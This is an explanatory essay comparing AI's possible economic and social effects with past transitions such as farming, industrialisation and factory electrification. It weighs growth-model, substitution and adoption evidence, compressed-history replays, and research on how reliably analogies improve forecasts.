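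Both comparisons have merit because they identify something that steam engines and motors could not do, but they also leave a lot out. An immigrant may find odd jobs within a week but need many years to reach a position that uses all their skills, often because employers don't trust foreign qualifications. Companies would have similar doubts about letting an AI run a department. Settlers brought tools, laws and trading partners with them, and usually had military backing. Branwen's artists were easy to replace because he was the only customer, could judge the result at a glance, and had no colleagues or regulators to persuade. These conditions hold for plenty of freelance work but not for running a hospital.

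Byrnes did not think such a worker existed when he made the comparison. *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a bundle of chips, software and robots that can, without supervision, do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, he still expected AGI to need a different kind of learning algorithm. He said language models had come further than he would have guessed but had shortcomings that would never go away. The models have improved a good deal since, so his view of them may need revising sooner than his view of AGI.

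### A new growth mode

Robin Hanson groups AI with farming and industry in his account of growth modes. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a more recent version of his forecast than the ones in his papers. In that version, he says the world economy is likely to enter a transition some time in the next few centuries. The transition would last "roughly a decade", after which the economy may double "every few months or faster". An economy that doubled every four months would grow eightfold in a year.

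The growth-mode view bases its estimates of the size and speed of the next transition on past accelerations, and relies little on how AI works. Hanson thinks growth has been steady in recent times because any single innovation is tiny compared with the world economy. A forecaster who agrees should expect most impressive technologies, including most uses of AI, to leave the growth rate unchanged, unless one lets the economy expand in a new way. The predicted ten-year transition is slower than the one in the settler comparison, and its date is far vaguer than either Crawford's or Byrnes's.

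AI could start a new growth mode by restarting Kremer's loop between people and ideas. *A bullish view of AI that's not so bullish* quotes a magazine article according to which truly explosive growth depends on AI replacing labour in "the hardest task of all: making technology better".

### Nothing in human history

Byrnes offered the immigrant comparison but thinks it also understates the change. In the discussion under *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, he says AGI would be "something entirely new" rather than a form of labour automation, and readers quote his description of it as a new intelligent species, eventually faster, smarter and more numerous than people. In every past transition, humans invented the technology, decided whether to adopt it, and owned what it produced. If AGIs did all of this instead, none of the speeds of past transitions would apply.

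His most careful argument for this is in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, which argues that AGI would bring three well-tested economic principles into conflict. When the number of workers rises, people find new things for them to do, so labour keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product rises, factories expand and the product gets cheaper. And no economy sustains growth far above 100% a year. AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured product, so its price should stay high by the first principle and fall by the second. While the price was high, manufacturers could make a fortune by building more AGI, and while it was low, AGI entrepreneurs could make a fortune by finding new uses for it. Supply and demand would keep driving each other up, and growth would exceed the third principle's limit.

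The argument holds if AGI meets his definition and nothing else runs short. A reader objected that the slowest input, perhaps electricity or chip factories, would set the pace. Byrnes answered that businesses would design around any scarce component, and that human-level intelligence can run on sugar, water and oxygen, as it does in brains. His reply answers whether a limit would be permanent, but not how long the redesign would take, which is what matters for a forecast of the next decade.

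In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works through a similar case with a less dramatic outcome. He assumes that computers can perform all economically valuable work, and he calls work "bottleneck" if growth cannot continue without it. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the rest. Output then rises in a straight line with computing power, so growth eventually depends on how fast companies can build more of it. If they doubled it every year, output would eventually double every year too. Wages would settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Full substitution would therefore bring unprecedented growth, but an observer could estimate its pace from the construction of data centres and power stations.

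People who hold this last view sometimes attribute their opponents' position to wishful thinking. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the Princeton essay stays popular mainly because people want it to be true. But many people would also like to live through an age of boundless wealth, so motives are weak evidence against either view. Treating AI as unprecedented leaves forecasters without a benchmark. Byrnes has to derive his speeds from assumptions about machines that nobody has built, and those assumptions can't be checked against history.

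### Does AI replace people or assist them?

Most of this disagreement is about whether AI substitutes for human labour or complements it. The answer can change over time. Horses, for example, complemented railways for most of a century before being replaced by tractors.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which describes how readily producers swap one input for another. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other, producers use about σ% less of it relative to the other. The constant-elasticity formula that Hanson used to join growth modes works here as well, with x as the work AI does, y as the work people do, and

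a = 1 − 1/σ.

The table gives total output when AI and people start out contributing equally and only AI's contribution grows. Output begins at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | AI's work doubles | AI's work grows tenfold | AI's work grows 100-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 | None |

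When the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work is below 1, the amount of human work limits total output, however much work AI does. At an elasticity of 0.25, output can rise by at most 26%, and most of that gain comes from the first doubling of AI work.

The 0.25 figure comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the most direct evidence so far. The economists studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's internal records to see when developers adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users were using AI privately by the time of the study.

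The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. With all the tools together, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, the bundles of changes that developers save, rose by 180%, but the number of projects they worked on rose by 50% and software releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from how quickly the gains shrank. They also found more new apps in four large app stores, though the growth was slight in one. People did not use new apps more in the apps' first three months.

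This is strong evidence for the technology view, at least for public software between 2022 and 2026. Simple autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside a programmer raised them by 20%. If those effects compound, they account for the full 30%, and autonomous agents, the tools most like an independent worker, had so far added almost nothing to releases. But the study leaves out software that companies build for their own use. An elasticity estimated from these tools also applies only to the work they left to people, so a model whose code needed less checking would change the estimate.

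In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that better models won't make much difference. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and taking responsibility for what the team delivers. AI has reduced the work of building, which was never the main constraint. They cite a 2019 review in which coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time, depending on the study. If AI did all the coding instantly and nothing else changed, a developer would get 10% more done at the low end of that range and about two and a half times as much done at the high end. The 30% rise in releases is consistent with AI having removed 23% of the work.

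The best-known figure for the worker view is therefore only weak evidence for it. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes the figure from a securities filing by Anthropic, which develops Claude. The figure is strong evidence that AI can substitute for people in writing code, even at a company whose product depends on that code. But Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work, as the sandwich predicts.

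Employment figures also support this. Since March 2025 New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to tick the box, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think layoffs are the wrong thing to watch, since firms find it easier to hire fewer people. They cite a study by Federal Reserve economists in which American software employment kept growing after ChatGPT, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over five years that would leave about 14% fewer jobs than without AI. The study suggests that AI already replaces some labour, even in an occupation that is still growing.

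The two Princeton authors think demand may eventually raise employment, because people buy much more software when it gets cheaper. Farming lost workers partly because people can eat only so much. They add that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, elevator operator, though others, such as telegraph operator, disappeared when people no longer needed the service.

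Their weakest claim is that deciding and delivering resist automation for reasons other than the limits of AI. They say today's AI is too unreliable for a team to ship important code that nobody has checked, which is a limit of AI. They reply that if AI became reliable enough, societies could still choose to keep people accountable through law and shared norms. This is a reasonable policy, but the forecast then depends on governments and companies adopting it, and on their rivals doing the same.

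### Can AI do the work of its own adoption?

A technology that substitutes for workers can still spread slowly. The power loom replaced hand weavers, but people had to build it, house it and learn to run it, and the weavers' trade took decades to disappear. To spread in months, AI would have to replace workers and also do most of the work of its own installation.

*Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post, quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities, which says commentators assume that because AI can speed up its own improvement, its use in the economy will compound in the same way. On the worker view, however, adoption is itself work. Someone has to connect a company's records to the new system, rewrite its procedures and test the result, and an AI that could do this work would speed up adoption.

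How much AI would shorten the wait depends on the steps it cannot do. Cowen puts the delay for electricity at up to 40 years. Suppose adopting AI took a similar series of steps, each waiting for the one before, and AI did some of them ten times as fast. Adoption would take 22 years if AI sped up half of the steps, and 7.6 years if it sped up 90%. Cutting the time to one year would require AI to do at least 97.5% of the work, even if it did that work instantly. People who expect adoption within months are therefore assuming that almost no step has to wait for a regulator, a contract or a sceptical manager, while those who expect it to take several decades are assuming that AI will help little with any step.

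The best evidence for quick adoption comes from the AI companies themselves. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that among OpenAI's employees, the company's agent Codex produced 99.8% of the combined tokens (small pieces of text) from Codex and ChatGPT. In October, *AI adoption and use*, from the research group Epoch AI, reported that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

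These figures moderately support the worker view. They show that an organisation can rebuild its routines around agents within months when its staff know the models well, pay almost nothing to use them and have their managers' support. Few employers meet these conditions. An agent also produces far more text than a chat does, so the 99.8% exaggerates Codex's share of the useful work. Doubling every month means growing about 4,000-fold in a year, which no budget could sustain. Spending also doesn't measure how much the research produces.

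AI has certainly reached people quickly outside these companies. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, up from over 800 million about a year earlier in Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). If use follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of six billion people, those two figures imply a 10-to-90 time of about nine years. With a ceiling of two billion, it would be between five and six years.

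The user figures are strong evidence that AI will not take decades to reach people. They do little to show whether AI is more like a new technology or a new worker, because someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as a weekly user. Narayanan's slides report that workers used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours, even though it already had many users. That range predates the spread of agents and is probably too low now. Even at 3.5%, making those hours 30% more productive would raise total output by only about 1%.

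National statistics show no jump in productivity so far. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), American output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before, which is at the low end of the range of growth over the past two years. This fits the technology view best, and it rules out the idea that AI was already doing a large part of the country's work at little cost. It is weak evidence about the next few years, because all four views allow for a period in which AI improves while the national figures stay flat, and Cowen's extra half a point would be very hard to detect in a single year's growth.

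As with factory electrification, change may come faster through new companies than through reforming old ones. A company that starts with AI agents has no old routines to replace, and if it can undercut its rivals, it doesn't matter how slowly they adapt. This would be a peaceful version of the settlers' pattern. It works best where customers can switch easily, as with software, and hardly at all in the public sector that Cowen has in mind.

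### What each view expects next

The four views can agree about the present and still make different predictions:

| View | What it expects in the next few years | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | Better models do little to close the gap between code and releases, and American growth stays near 2.5% | Finished output jumps soon after a new model appears, in firms that changed nothing else |
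| New worker | Firms hand over whole jobs within a year or two of AI becoming good enough, and companies with almost no staff win customers from established ones | AI does every part of a job well for several years and people still hold most of the positions |
| New growth mode | The real output of some sector doubles every few months and keeps doing so as the sector grows | Every fast-growing sector slows down while it is still a small part of the economy |
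| No precedent | A different kind of AI founds companies and pursues aims of its own, with little warning in economic statistics | AI of that kind arrives and spreads at an ordinary pace |

The growth-mode view is the hardest to refute this way. Hanson allows a few centuries for the next mode to begin, so a decade without one would barely count against it. The technology view is the easiest to refute, because Demirer and colleagues found that the effects of AI tools on developers' work follow the launches of major models. Researchers can repeat the measurement after each launch and see whether software releases have started to keep up with the amount of code written.

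In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell suggest watching employment and labour's share of income across the whole economy. Wages have long made up about 60% of income. Full employment would suggest that people had moved into work where customers value a human being, while a collapse in labour's share would suggest general substitution. Imas and Trammell also warn that the main American database of what each occupation involves is poor and rarely updated, so the early stages could be hard to see. A fall of a few percentage points in labour's share would not identify the cause either, because estimates of the share depend heavily on which prices the researcher uses, as Britain's experience shows.

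Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is behaving like a quickly spreading technology in most of the economy, and somewhat more like a new worker inside the companies that build it. This is consistent with forecasts of much faster change, because those forecasts are about AI that can also make decisions, check work and handle installation. The speed at which factories adopted the electric motor can't help predict whether such AI will arrive within five years or thirty, because that depends on how the technology develops.

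## Compressing past centuries into a few years

Forecasters who do expect such AI soon often try to convey its effects by imagining a stretch of history at higher speed. The exercise is older than AI forecasting. In *The Space Challenge* (1962), a speech asking Americans to support a Moon landing, President John F. Kennedy condensed 50,000 years of human history into 50. On that scale, Christianity was less than two years old, and penicillin, television and nuclear power had arrived the week before.

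### The compression factor

The compression factor is the length of the original period divided by the length of the replay. Kennedy's factor was 1,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses a factor of ten, fitting the century from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. In that replay, astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is more likely than not to bring a century of technological progress in a decade, and possibly much more. If it brings much more, they suggest, the past thousand years would be a better comparison, for a factor of 100.

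*The Renaissance FOOM* compresses the period from 1340 to 2020 into five years, a speedup of 136 times (680 / 5). ("Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in AI's abilities.) The essay credits the idea to a short post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, and says the post compressed 500 years into five. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the essay under its rule against AI-assisted writing, so it is useful here only as an illustration.

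| Replay | Factor | Christianity's growth from AD 40 to 300 takes | A 30-year generation lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years in 10 | 10 | 26 years | 3 years |
| 500 years in 5 | 100 | 2.6 years | 110 days |
| 680 years in 5 | 136 | 1.9 years | 81 days |
| 50,000 years in 50 | 1,000 | 3 months | 11 days |

Demis Hassabis's comparison with the Industrial Revolution resembles these replays but also changes how much history is replayed. Crouse's *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (2025) reports that he was a little more cautious about the speed in 2025, when he told The Guardian that the change would be "maybe 10 times faster". The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* turns his comparison into ten revolutions in one decade. At their original speed, ten revolutions in a row would take a thousand years, so the speedup is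 again a factor of 100.

Only the tenfold speed can be illustrated by replaying a real century. At that speed, the move to towns in England and Wales between 1801 and 1851 would take five years. Towns would have to absorb an extra 3% or so of the whole population every year, and builders would have to work about ten times as fast.

Kennedy's factor mainly makes the arithmetic easy, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse support theirs with a model. In the model, more research effort produces more progress, but with diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries are made first and researchers duplicate one another's work. A century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, or about 1.6-fold in ten years. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort keeps growing fivefold a year after it matches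 human effort, or about ten million-fold in a decade. Even if experiments and equipment raised the requirement to 10,000-fold, AI research effort would grow a thousand times more than required.

Many AI researchers find a tenfold speedup in technological progress plausible. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues report that most respondents gave at least even odds to progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years of human-level AI. The median answer for explosive progress within two years was only 20%. Neither question covered how fast societies would change.

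A replay can also exaggerate the pace of past change. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, suggests that history books may give roughly equal space to longer and longer periods as they go further back. Recent events would then look crowded together even if the pace of change had been constant. This effect has misled forecasters before. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

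### What would have to speed up

Compressed by a factor of 136, the growth in the number of Christians from 1,000 to 6 million takes 23 months. A congregation of 100 has to gain three or four members every 2.7 days instead of every year, and the number of Christians doubles every eight weeks. If people convert mainly through friends and relatives, those relationships also have to develop 136 times as fast. The compressed rate is some 16 times faster than the spread of conversion on the Pacific islands, which was itself about eight times as fast as in Rome.

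Replaying history at a single faster speed assumes that every part of the process accelerates equally. If it did, the people living through it might not notice, a possibility Hutter (2012) raises in *Can Intelligence Explode?* MacAskill and Moorhouse write that under uniform acceleration, history would take the same course, only sooner. They then drop that assumption and imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 with all its new technology, but with everybody awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day.

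*The Renaissance FOOM* compresses 680 years into five but is inconsistent about whether human lives speed up too. Its narrator lives through all five years, but when Darwin publishes *The Origin of Species* in August of the fourth year, the narrator doesn't believe it and the narrator's children do. For the children to differ from their parent in this way, they would have to grow up in about two months. The original 680 years included more than 20 generations, so nobody had to accept both the printing press and the theory of evolution. If the same changes really happened in five years, the same adults would have to give up one belief after another.

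The parts of a transition have different limits:

| Part | What limits its speed | Could AI make it ten times faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and writing | The number of capable minds and how fast they work | Yes, most easily in mathematics and software |
| Experiments | Equipment, and how long the thing under study takes | Partly, through better designs and simulations |
| Construction | Materials, machines and workers | Perhaps, once robots can do most of the work |
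| Elections and law | Terms of office, notice periods and negotiation | Only if people change the rules |
| Trust between people | Repeated dealings over time | Probably not |
| Replacement of generations | How long people take to grow up and how long they live | No |

AI could help most with the first row. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up more than particle physics or drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. They also expect construction to speed up gradually at first, because people will have to help build the first capable robots. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, makes a related complaint that the phrase "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Horsepower did increase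 enormously, but it was one input among many.

### Factory electrification at uneven speed

The electrification of American factories shows how much the slow parts of a transition matter. The productivity surge came 36 years after the first working motors. Sped up by a factor of 136, that gap would last 97 days.

To see what happens at uneven speed, divide the period from 1883 to 1919 at 1904, when engineers were already recommending individual motors. The first 21 years went mostly on improving motors and learning how to use them. In the next 15, toolmakers redesigned their machines, power companies built networks, and factory owners waited until it paid to replace their old plants. Suppose each of these three jobs took the full 15 years and went on alongside the others. Steps that follow one another add up, while steps that run side by side take as long as the slowest. The total is then

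years of research + the longest of the three later jobs.

| What runs ten times as fast | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 + 15 = 36 years | None |
| Research | 2.1 + 15 = 17.1 years | 2.1 times |
| Research and machine design | 2.1 + 15 = 17.1 years | 2.1 times |
| Research, machine design and power networks | 2.1 + 15 = 17.1 years | 2.1 times |
| Everything | 2.1 + 1.5 = 3.6 years | 10 times |

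Speeding up machine design and power networks saves no time, because the old factories still have to be replaced. Even if the research took no time, electrification would still take 15 years. The quickest way to shorten the total is to speed up the slowest step, which is replacing the plants. If owners did this twice as fast and the other work kept up, the total would fall from 17.1 years to 9.6.

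This simplified history makes the slow step look too rigid. Faster research would have shortened the wait somewhat, because better machines and cheaper electricity would have arrived sooner and made the old plants unprofitable earlier. Pressure can similarly speed up changes in rules and habits, but it can't shorten the time a child takes to grow up.

MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to the slowest-step argument by saying that overall technological progress depends on the average across fields, so one slow field doesn't hold back the rest. If half of all fields advanced 20 times as fast and the other half did not speed up, the average speedup would be 10.5 times. They add that when experiments are scarce, AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful ones and analysing the results.

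The answer works for a total, such as the number of discoveries a civilisation makes in a decade, but not for a chain of steps that all have to happen, such as testing and approving a drug. Changing how most people live usually involves such a chain. The thousandfold margin in their model has the same weakness. Ten thousand times as many researchers could design a better five-year study, or find a way to avoid needing one, but if the study is necessary, they still have to wait five years.

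AI might also bypass the slow steps. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, from the blog Second Thoughts, accepts that regulation and worries about jobs will slow AI "for a while", then imagines robots on the asteroid Ceres, where nobody needs a permit or loses a job. Ten thousand robots land there in 2055 and start building more. Their number doubles every year for ten years and every six months after that, reaching about ten trillion by 2075.

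The arithmetic is correct, and the scenario shows that institutions slow down only what depends on them. But it requires 30 years of preparation followed by 20 years of doubling. The slow steps also still happen, only later, because industry on an asteroid changes how most people live only when its products reach Earth, where laws, jobs and habits slow change.

### Decisions that fall due too fast

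MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about faster technological change because institutions may not speed up with it. If technology advances ten times as fast while governments work at their usual pace, decisions will have to be made before anyone is ready to make them. Suppose a government can only just keep up with the questions new technology raises today. If those questions start arriving ten times as fast, it will have a backlog of nine years' work after one year.

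Their most vivid example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which in the tenfold replay lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. A Soviet submarine officer, Vasili Arkhipov, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. The president's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

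This is good evidence that time to think mattered in 1962, but weaker evidence that faster technology would have taken it away. Some of the deadlines depended on physical work. Soviet crews were preparing missile sites and ships were crossing the Atlantic, and the 31-hour version requires the ships to sail ten times as fast. Threats that somebody has to build usually give governments more time. The argument is stronger for threats made of information, such as a new method of cyberattack, which can spread as fast as people or machines can copy it.

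Advice from AI could help people decide faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that human brains and institutional schedules will still slow decisions down. Negotiating a treaty can take years, and so can replacing an unsuitable leader whose term has just begun. They therefore want governments to start preparing early, for instance by training officials to use AI and agreeing on a sign that the acceleration has begun. Hassabis seems to share the concern, since McDowell reports that he wants "fleet-footed" regulation that can keep pace with the technology.

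### When institutions acted quickly

Governments can move much faster than usual. The United States authorised its first Covid vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same episode as an example of delay, because a key meeting of the regulator's advisers came almost a month after the trial results. One possible reason is a rule that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If everything except the notice period had gone ten times as fast, a 30-day wait would have shrunk to

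15 + 15 / 10 = 16.5 days,

not to three. But lawmakers can shorten a notice period. Nobody could have shortened the trial in the same way, since researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease.

In the tenfold replay of the century, governments create the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union within eight months. They actually took less than seven years, which was quick for so many lasting institutions. Some of the speed came from earlier preparation. The 1944 conference that designed the IMF and the World Bank lasted about three weeks, but British and American officials had already spent more than two years on drafts.

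These cases suggest that institutions can speed up when they have to. If governments can act several times faster in an emergency, technology has to accelerate by more than that before they fall hopelessly behind. But in 2020 they could put other business aside to deal with one virus, and in the 1940s a world war had already convinced them that they needed new institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect several crises in rapid succession, including new weapons and attempts to seize power with AI. Governments can't put everything else aside for each of these at once.

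## Checking a comparison before relying on it

Nobody can yet tell how accurate a comparison between AI and the Industrial Revolution is, because the outcome is still years away. But researchers have tested forecasting by analogy on smaller problems, where they could check the forecasts against what happened.

### Do analogies improve forecasts?

In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked people to predict the decisions made in eight real conflicts, including a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover bid and a dispute between nations preparing for war. They disguised the conflicts or chose obscure ones, and offered three to six possible decisions for each. Students were right 29% of the time and experts using their own judgement 32%, compared with the 28% expected from random guessing.

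Experts with at least five years' experience made slightly worse forecasts than those with less. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, experts were right 28% of the time when they felt sure of a forecast and 41% of the time when they doubted it. These differences could be luck, since there were only about a hundred expert forecasts, but there is no sign that experience or confidence helped.

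Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, then had experts use analogies systematically. Each expert listed as many similar past cases as possible, rated how similar they were, and matched each case's outcome to the possible decisions. An administrator derived the forecast from these answers. Accuracy rose to 46%, and to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies on their own and had direct experience of the closest one. Collaboration between experts made no difference to accuracy.

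This is a real improvement, but the method still failed more than half the time. The 60% may also partly reflect selection, since people who know two similar disputes may be better forecasters anyway. Eight conflicts are a small sample, given that the accuracy of unaided experts ranged from 0% on a telephone company takeover to 73% on the nurses' dispute.

Imagining similar cases didn't help. In another experiment, Green and Armstrong told some students to assume there were 100 situations like the one described and to estimate how many would end each way. These students were right 33% of the time, the same rate as students who just picked the most likely decision. The benefit of analogies probably comes from knowing how real cases ended.

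Later tests of structured analogies are mostly favourable. Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, cite an analysis of ten comparisons in which the method cut forecasting error by 40% on average. Their own test adds little to that evidence. They asked business students to predict, from five possible answers, how many of its objectives a disguised European space mission would achieve. Accuracy was 22.64% without help, 27.27% with a looser version of structured analogies, and 57.14% when students discussed analogies in groups.

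Those percentages correspond to 12 right answers out of 53, 12 out of 44, and four groups out of seven, although the paper reports 45 students and eight groups. So the number of right answers was the same with and without analogies. The groups did better, but their members had already worked on the same question twice. They also had two hours instead of a few minutes, and they had internet access, although the mission they were forecasting had already flown.

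A much larger body of evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 55,463 forecasts of world events and the forecasters' written reasons. Forecasters who compared an event with a class of similar past events tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between forecasters. Those who took the "inside view", reasoning only from the details of the case, tended to be less accurate. Forecasters' use of analogies did not help predict their accuracy once the analysis included other features of their reasoning.

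These are correlations, and careful people may simply be more likely to look up past cases. Statistical reasoning also has a very small weight in the model, so a feature can be useful even if its weight is small. Still, the results fit the experiments, in which several real cases were more helpful than a single striking resemblance.

### Using a whole class of cases

Reference-class forecasting goes further by replacing the expert's chosen analogies with records of every comparable case the forecaster can find. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a method for large construction projects. The forecaster collects finished projects of the same type, ranks them by how far they went over budget, and adds an allowance based on those overruns to the new project's estimate.

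In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI prepared figures on cost overruns for the British government. Of the 46 rail projects in their comparison group, half had overruns of 40% or less, and four fifths had overruns of 57% or less. A proposed Edinburgh tram line had a basic estimate of £255 million, so it needed a budget of about £400 million (255 × 1.57) for an 80% chance of staying within it. The planners had allowed only £320 million, including a reserve.

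In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared the method with common alternatives on real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and duration. It works well for projects because many have been completed, their costs are on record, and the causes of overruns recur.

The need for many cases follows from a simple argument. Suppose that n past cases and the new one all come from the same process, so that each is equally likely to be the most extreme. The chance that the new case falls outside the range of the old ones is then

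2 / (n + 1).

Even if AI belongs in the same class as the transitions to farming and industry, there is a 67% chance that its speed will fall outside the range set by those two cases. With 46 past cases, the chance would be about 4%.

Forecasters can still use past cases to estimate how likely an invention is, but the estimate depends heavily on what they count as an attempt. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a framework by the researcher Tom Davidson that treats the search for AGI as a series of failed trials. Its simplest form uses a rule devised by Pierre-Simon Laplace, which puts the chance of success after n failures at 1 / (n + 2). If every year since the field's founding workshop in 1956 counts as a trial, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success in the next year is 1.4%. If a trial is instead a fixed increase in the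 computing power used for research, many trials now fit into one year. Depending on such choices, the framework's central estimates for the arrival of AGI range from the 2030s to mid-century.

### Scoring recent AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, but only slightly. Events they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

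Some forecasts of AI progress were far too conservative. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

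A different set of forecasts looks more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters underestimated progress more often than they overestimated it, but the size of their errors depends on the questions and on who answered them.

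Todd did not sort forecasters by method, so the scores can't show whether historical analogies helped or hurt. Most of the questions were about what AI could do or how much its makers would earn, and few people would use past transitions, such as the adoption of steam engines, to answer them. Todd attributes some of his own errors to choosing between two recent trends. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and he often set his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued.

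On the question closest to a social transition, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Someone using electricity as a benchmark would have predicted the same, but so would many people who expect explosive growth a few years later. The scores are a good reason to distrust slow forecasts of AI's abilities, but a much weaker reason to forecast that societies will change sooner.

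### How comparisons go wrong

A list of benchmarks made up of farming, Christianity, printing and steam contains only changes that succeeded, so anyone who uses it to judge whether AI will transform society is bound to conclude that it will. If every case on a list is famous, the failures are probably missing. For example, supersonic passenger flight looked like the future of aviation when Concorde entered service in 1976, but it ended in 2003 without a successor. A better list would contain the inventions that well-informed people in a chosen past year expected to change society. The forecaster can then count how many did.

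People also choose cases to suit a conclusion they already hold. Even Green and Armstrong, who invented structured analogies, may have done so when they collected 26 past alarms that they considered similar to the alarm over global warming. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman checked the two he knew about. Green and Armstrong had coded one of these, the warning that radon gas in homes causes lung cancer, as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon protects people. A reader pointed out that they had coded none of the 26 forecasts as accurate.

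If a class contains only false warnings, it can only support the conclusion that the next warning is false too. Green and Armstrong ended up with such a class even though they had written down their criteria and asked experts with different views to nominate cases, so a formal procedure is not enough to prevent this. It would help more to have someone who doesn't know the purpose of the comparison code the cases, and to let a critic of the conclusion add to the list.

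A shortage of cases is hard to fix because large transitions are rare. Adding more figures for ancient societies helps little when many of them come from the same guesses. *Making AI Inevitable* criticizes writers of "big history", who look for patterns going back as far as the origin of the universe, for assuming that the scale of their subject justifies weak data. Forecasters can sometimes get more cases by studying smaller units, such as provinces or islands instead of an empire. Otherwise, they should give the full range of past speeds and expect the next case to fall outside it.

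Dates chosen in hindsight can make the past look slower than the present. English speakers began to talk widely about an "Industrial Revolution" only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures appeared in 1884, over a century after the usual starting date. Historians can trace a past transition back to its first obscure signs, whereas people usually date a new one from when they noticed it. To compare the two fairly, a forecaster can date both from a threshold that observers could have measured at the time, such as adoption by 1% of people.

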